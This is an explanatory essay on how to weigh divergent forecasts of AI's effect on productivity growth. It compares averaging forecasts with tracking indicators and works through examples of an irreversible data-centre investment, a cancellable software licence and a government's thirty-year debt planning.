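The internet, the Internet of Things and cloud computing are useful for checking the timing of AI forecasts. Goldman Sachs forecasts a ten-year boom but gives no start date. If the boom begins in 2031, a plan that runs from 2026 to 2036 will include only half of it. The bank's figure in the average then falls from 1.0 to 0.5 points a year, and the average of the four groups falls from 0.55 to 0.43. This correction applies only to forecasts that leave the date open or assume quick adoption.

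The earlier record also shows that forecasts of AI revenue or of the value of business uses do not belong in an average of growth forecasts, because much of that spending replaces other spending. A company that sells AI can still use them, but it should check what each total includes before comparing them.

A fixed discount on every forecast would be a mistake. Half of the scored forecasts for the earlier technologies were at least 40% too high, but three were close and three were too low, so halving them all would have made six of the twelve worse. Those forecasts were also of sales and devices, and their errors don't show that forecasts of GDP gains were too high. A discount would also count slow adoption twice in forecasts that already allow for it. Acemoglu's 0.07 assumes that firms will find AI profitable for only 23% of exposed tasks within ten years, and halving it would treat it as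 if it were as optimistic as a consultancy's best case.

### Averages or indicators?

The World Bank's first scenario for world growth uses the midpoint of published estimates, 0.6 points a year, and a simple model in which extra TFP growth passes directly into output. The Bank projects that potential growth will fall from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to about 2.2% this decade, so even an extra 0.6 points would not restore the earlier rate. The 0.6 figure is close to the grouped average of 0.55 but does not independently confirm it, because both draw on the same studies.

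Research on combining forecasts mostly supports simple averages. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) compiled a bibliography of more than 200 items, and Diebold and colleagues describe the good performance of simple averages as well established, even though they are not optimal in general. One explanation, from *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, is that estimating each expert's skill and correlations from a short record introduces new errors. AI forecasters have almost no record, so giving each group equal weight is a sensible default.

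That research applies less to a ten-year forecast of a new technology. The forecasts that Diebold and colleagues analysed look at most four quarters ahead, and growth was almost unpredictable by the third. Forecasters in such surveys also answer the same question every quarter, whereas AI forecasters disagree about how the economy works. The gain will be near 0.1 if Acemoglu is right and near 1.0 if Goldman Sachs is right, so the average of 0.55 might describe neither outcome.

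AI Frontiers argues that leaders should not "average the extremes, pick a camp, or wait for certainty". It would treat the forecasts as rival hypotheses and track data that could tell them apart:

- **Which work AI can do.** If pay falls for copywriters but holds up for nurses and teachers, Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks looks right. If pay gaps narrow across many occupations as AI spreads, faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably moving into the hard tasks too.
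- **How fast organisations adopt it.** The telling sign is whether use spreads from technology and finance into regulated fields such as health care.
- **Whether AI speeds up research.** Patents per dollar of research spending and success rates in clinical trials would rise, and research output would begin to depend more on computing power than on the number of researchers.

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics were ahead. But soon afterwards Federal Reserve staff wrote that they believed AI tools were already speeding up research, so the indicators may not all support the same conclusion.

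Scores on tests of AI's abilities would not settle much of the disagreement between forecasts. The survey by Karger and colleagues showed that most of the variance in economists' forecasts concerns how a given level of AI would affect the economy. The indicators that AI Frontiers proposes mostly avoid this problem because they measure wages, adoption and research output.

National productivity statistics are too noisy to help a strategist weight forecasts soon. Suppose productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year. The standard error of a four-year average is then 0.5 points. It would take 16 years of data to cut that to 0.25 points, which would put a gain of 0.5 points a year two standard errors above zero.

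Inputs to the forecasts should give earlier signals. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the share of suitable work that people do with AI rises from 10% in mid-2026 to 20%, 40% or 60% in 2030. If the share rose in a straight line, it would reach 15%, 25% or 35% by mid-2028, which a good survey could distinguish. The paths may be harder to distinguish at first, since the scenarios barely diverge until after 2027.

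A planner can also combine averages with indicators, starting with the weights behind the average and revising them as indicators come in. Suppose the planner considers gains of 0.1 and 1.0 equally likely, so the average is 0.55. If a survey then finds a level of adoption that is twice as likely in the high-gain case, the odds become two to one and the average rises to 0.70. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* gives both a central case and four alternative pathways. The central case raises US productivity by about 3.5% over a decade, or 0.34 points a year. The GDP of the G7 countries in 2060 is 8% higher in the best pathway and 4% lower in the worst.

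### A firm with two investments

The two approaches lead to different decisions when a firm cannot undo an investment. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million data centre that it could not resell. The centre is worth $25 million plus $15 million for each 0.1 percentage point that AI adds to annual TFP growth, so the project breaks even if AI adds 0.5 points a year.

With the plain average of 0.64, the expected profit is $21 million. If the firm treats the six forecasts as independent and assumes normal errors, it calculates a 27% chance of a loss. With the grouped average and a correlation of 0.6, the expected profit falls to $8 million, which still favours building, but the chance of a loss rises to 46%.

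A firm that tracks indicators can also wait. Suppose gains of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 points are equally likely, so the centre would be worth $40 million, $115 million or $175 million. Building now earns an average of $10 million. If the firm could wait two years, learn which case is true and lose $5 million from the delay, it would build in the two better cases and earn an average of about $27 million. Waiting is better until the delay costs $45 million. Real indicators would be less conclusive, which reduces the benefit of waiting.

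The same uncertainty hardly matters for an investment the firm can reverse. Suppose it can license AI software for $10 million a year and cancel after any year, and each year the software is worth a tenth of what the data centre would be worth in total. In the first year, the expected profit is $1 million and the worst loss is $6 million, and the firm renews only if the software is profitable. Averaging and tracking both favour buying the licence, and the firm learns from its own use how much time AI saves.

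AI companies are making the irreversible choice on a very large scale. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises a paper which reports that the five largest cloud companies invested about $380 billion in 2025 and estimates that they will invest $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. In the paper's model, where firms invest this much because they expect a boom, average growth rises from 2% to 7%. But a company may also invest because it fears falling behind its rivals. Its spending therefore does not reveal its private estimate of growth, which is a reason not to add the 7% to the list of forecasts.

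### A finance ministry with a thirty-year budget

Governments face the same choice over longer periods. Dynan and colleagues extend CBO's projections of US federal debt, which rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In their first scenario, extra TFP growth of 0.5 points a year in the nonfarm business sector, on top of CBO's 0.1, leaves GDP about 16% higher and debt 39 points of GDP lower than projected. If all the extra income goes to the best-paid fifth of households, who pay higher tax rates, debt is 49 points lower.

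A ministry that relied on the grouped average would plan for slightly more growth than this. The sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so 0.55 points for the whole economy equal 0.73 points in the sector, or 0.63 points more than CBO assumes. But a gain one standard error lower is 0.05 points, which is below CBO's assumption. With that smaller gain, debt would end up above 175% of GDP if the ministry had already cut taxes permanently based on the average. Extending a ten-year forecast to thirty years adds uncertainty.

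Even a perfect growth forecast would not be enough to predict the budget. About 30 of the 39 points come from noninterest government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Dynan and colleagues warn that some of this saving may not materialize, because policymakers have historically kept most such spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If faster growth did not raise interest rates, debt would be another 12 points lower.

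Dynan and colleagues look for policies that would help in several of their scenarios rather than weighting the scenarios. Waiting would let policymakers aim their response at the problems that emerge, but they might act too late, as they did when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s. They could instead start with measures that a later government could expand, such as modest public purchases of company shares or a limited programme for displaced workers.

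Small policies like these resemble the software licence more than the data centre, and judging them requires only a rough probability. If a programme costs $1 billion a year and would save $10 billion a year in a severe case, it is worthwhile when that case has more than a 10% chance.

A strategist can estimate such a chance from the survey by Karger and colleagues. The economists' forecasts for 2030 under rapid AI progress, reproduced in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), have TFP growth rising from 1% to 2%, unemployment rising from 4% to 6%, and the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62.6% to 59%. These changes are close to the most disruptive scenario in Dynan and colleagues, in which TFP growth rises by 1 point, unemployment rises by 2 and participation falls by 4. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 7% to 20%, so a programme with a 10% threshold is a close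 call, and one that costs half as much looks worthwhile.

The match is imperfect because Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall in participation by 2050 to AI. AI would therefore cause fewer job losses than in the scenario, and the programme would save less. An automatic trigger could cost even less, since the government would spend little until unemployment stayed above a chosen level, but an ordinary recession could also set it off.
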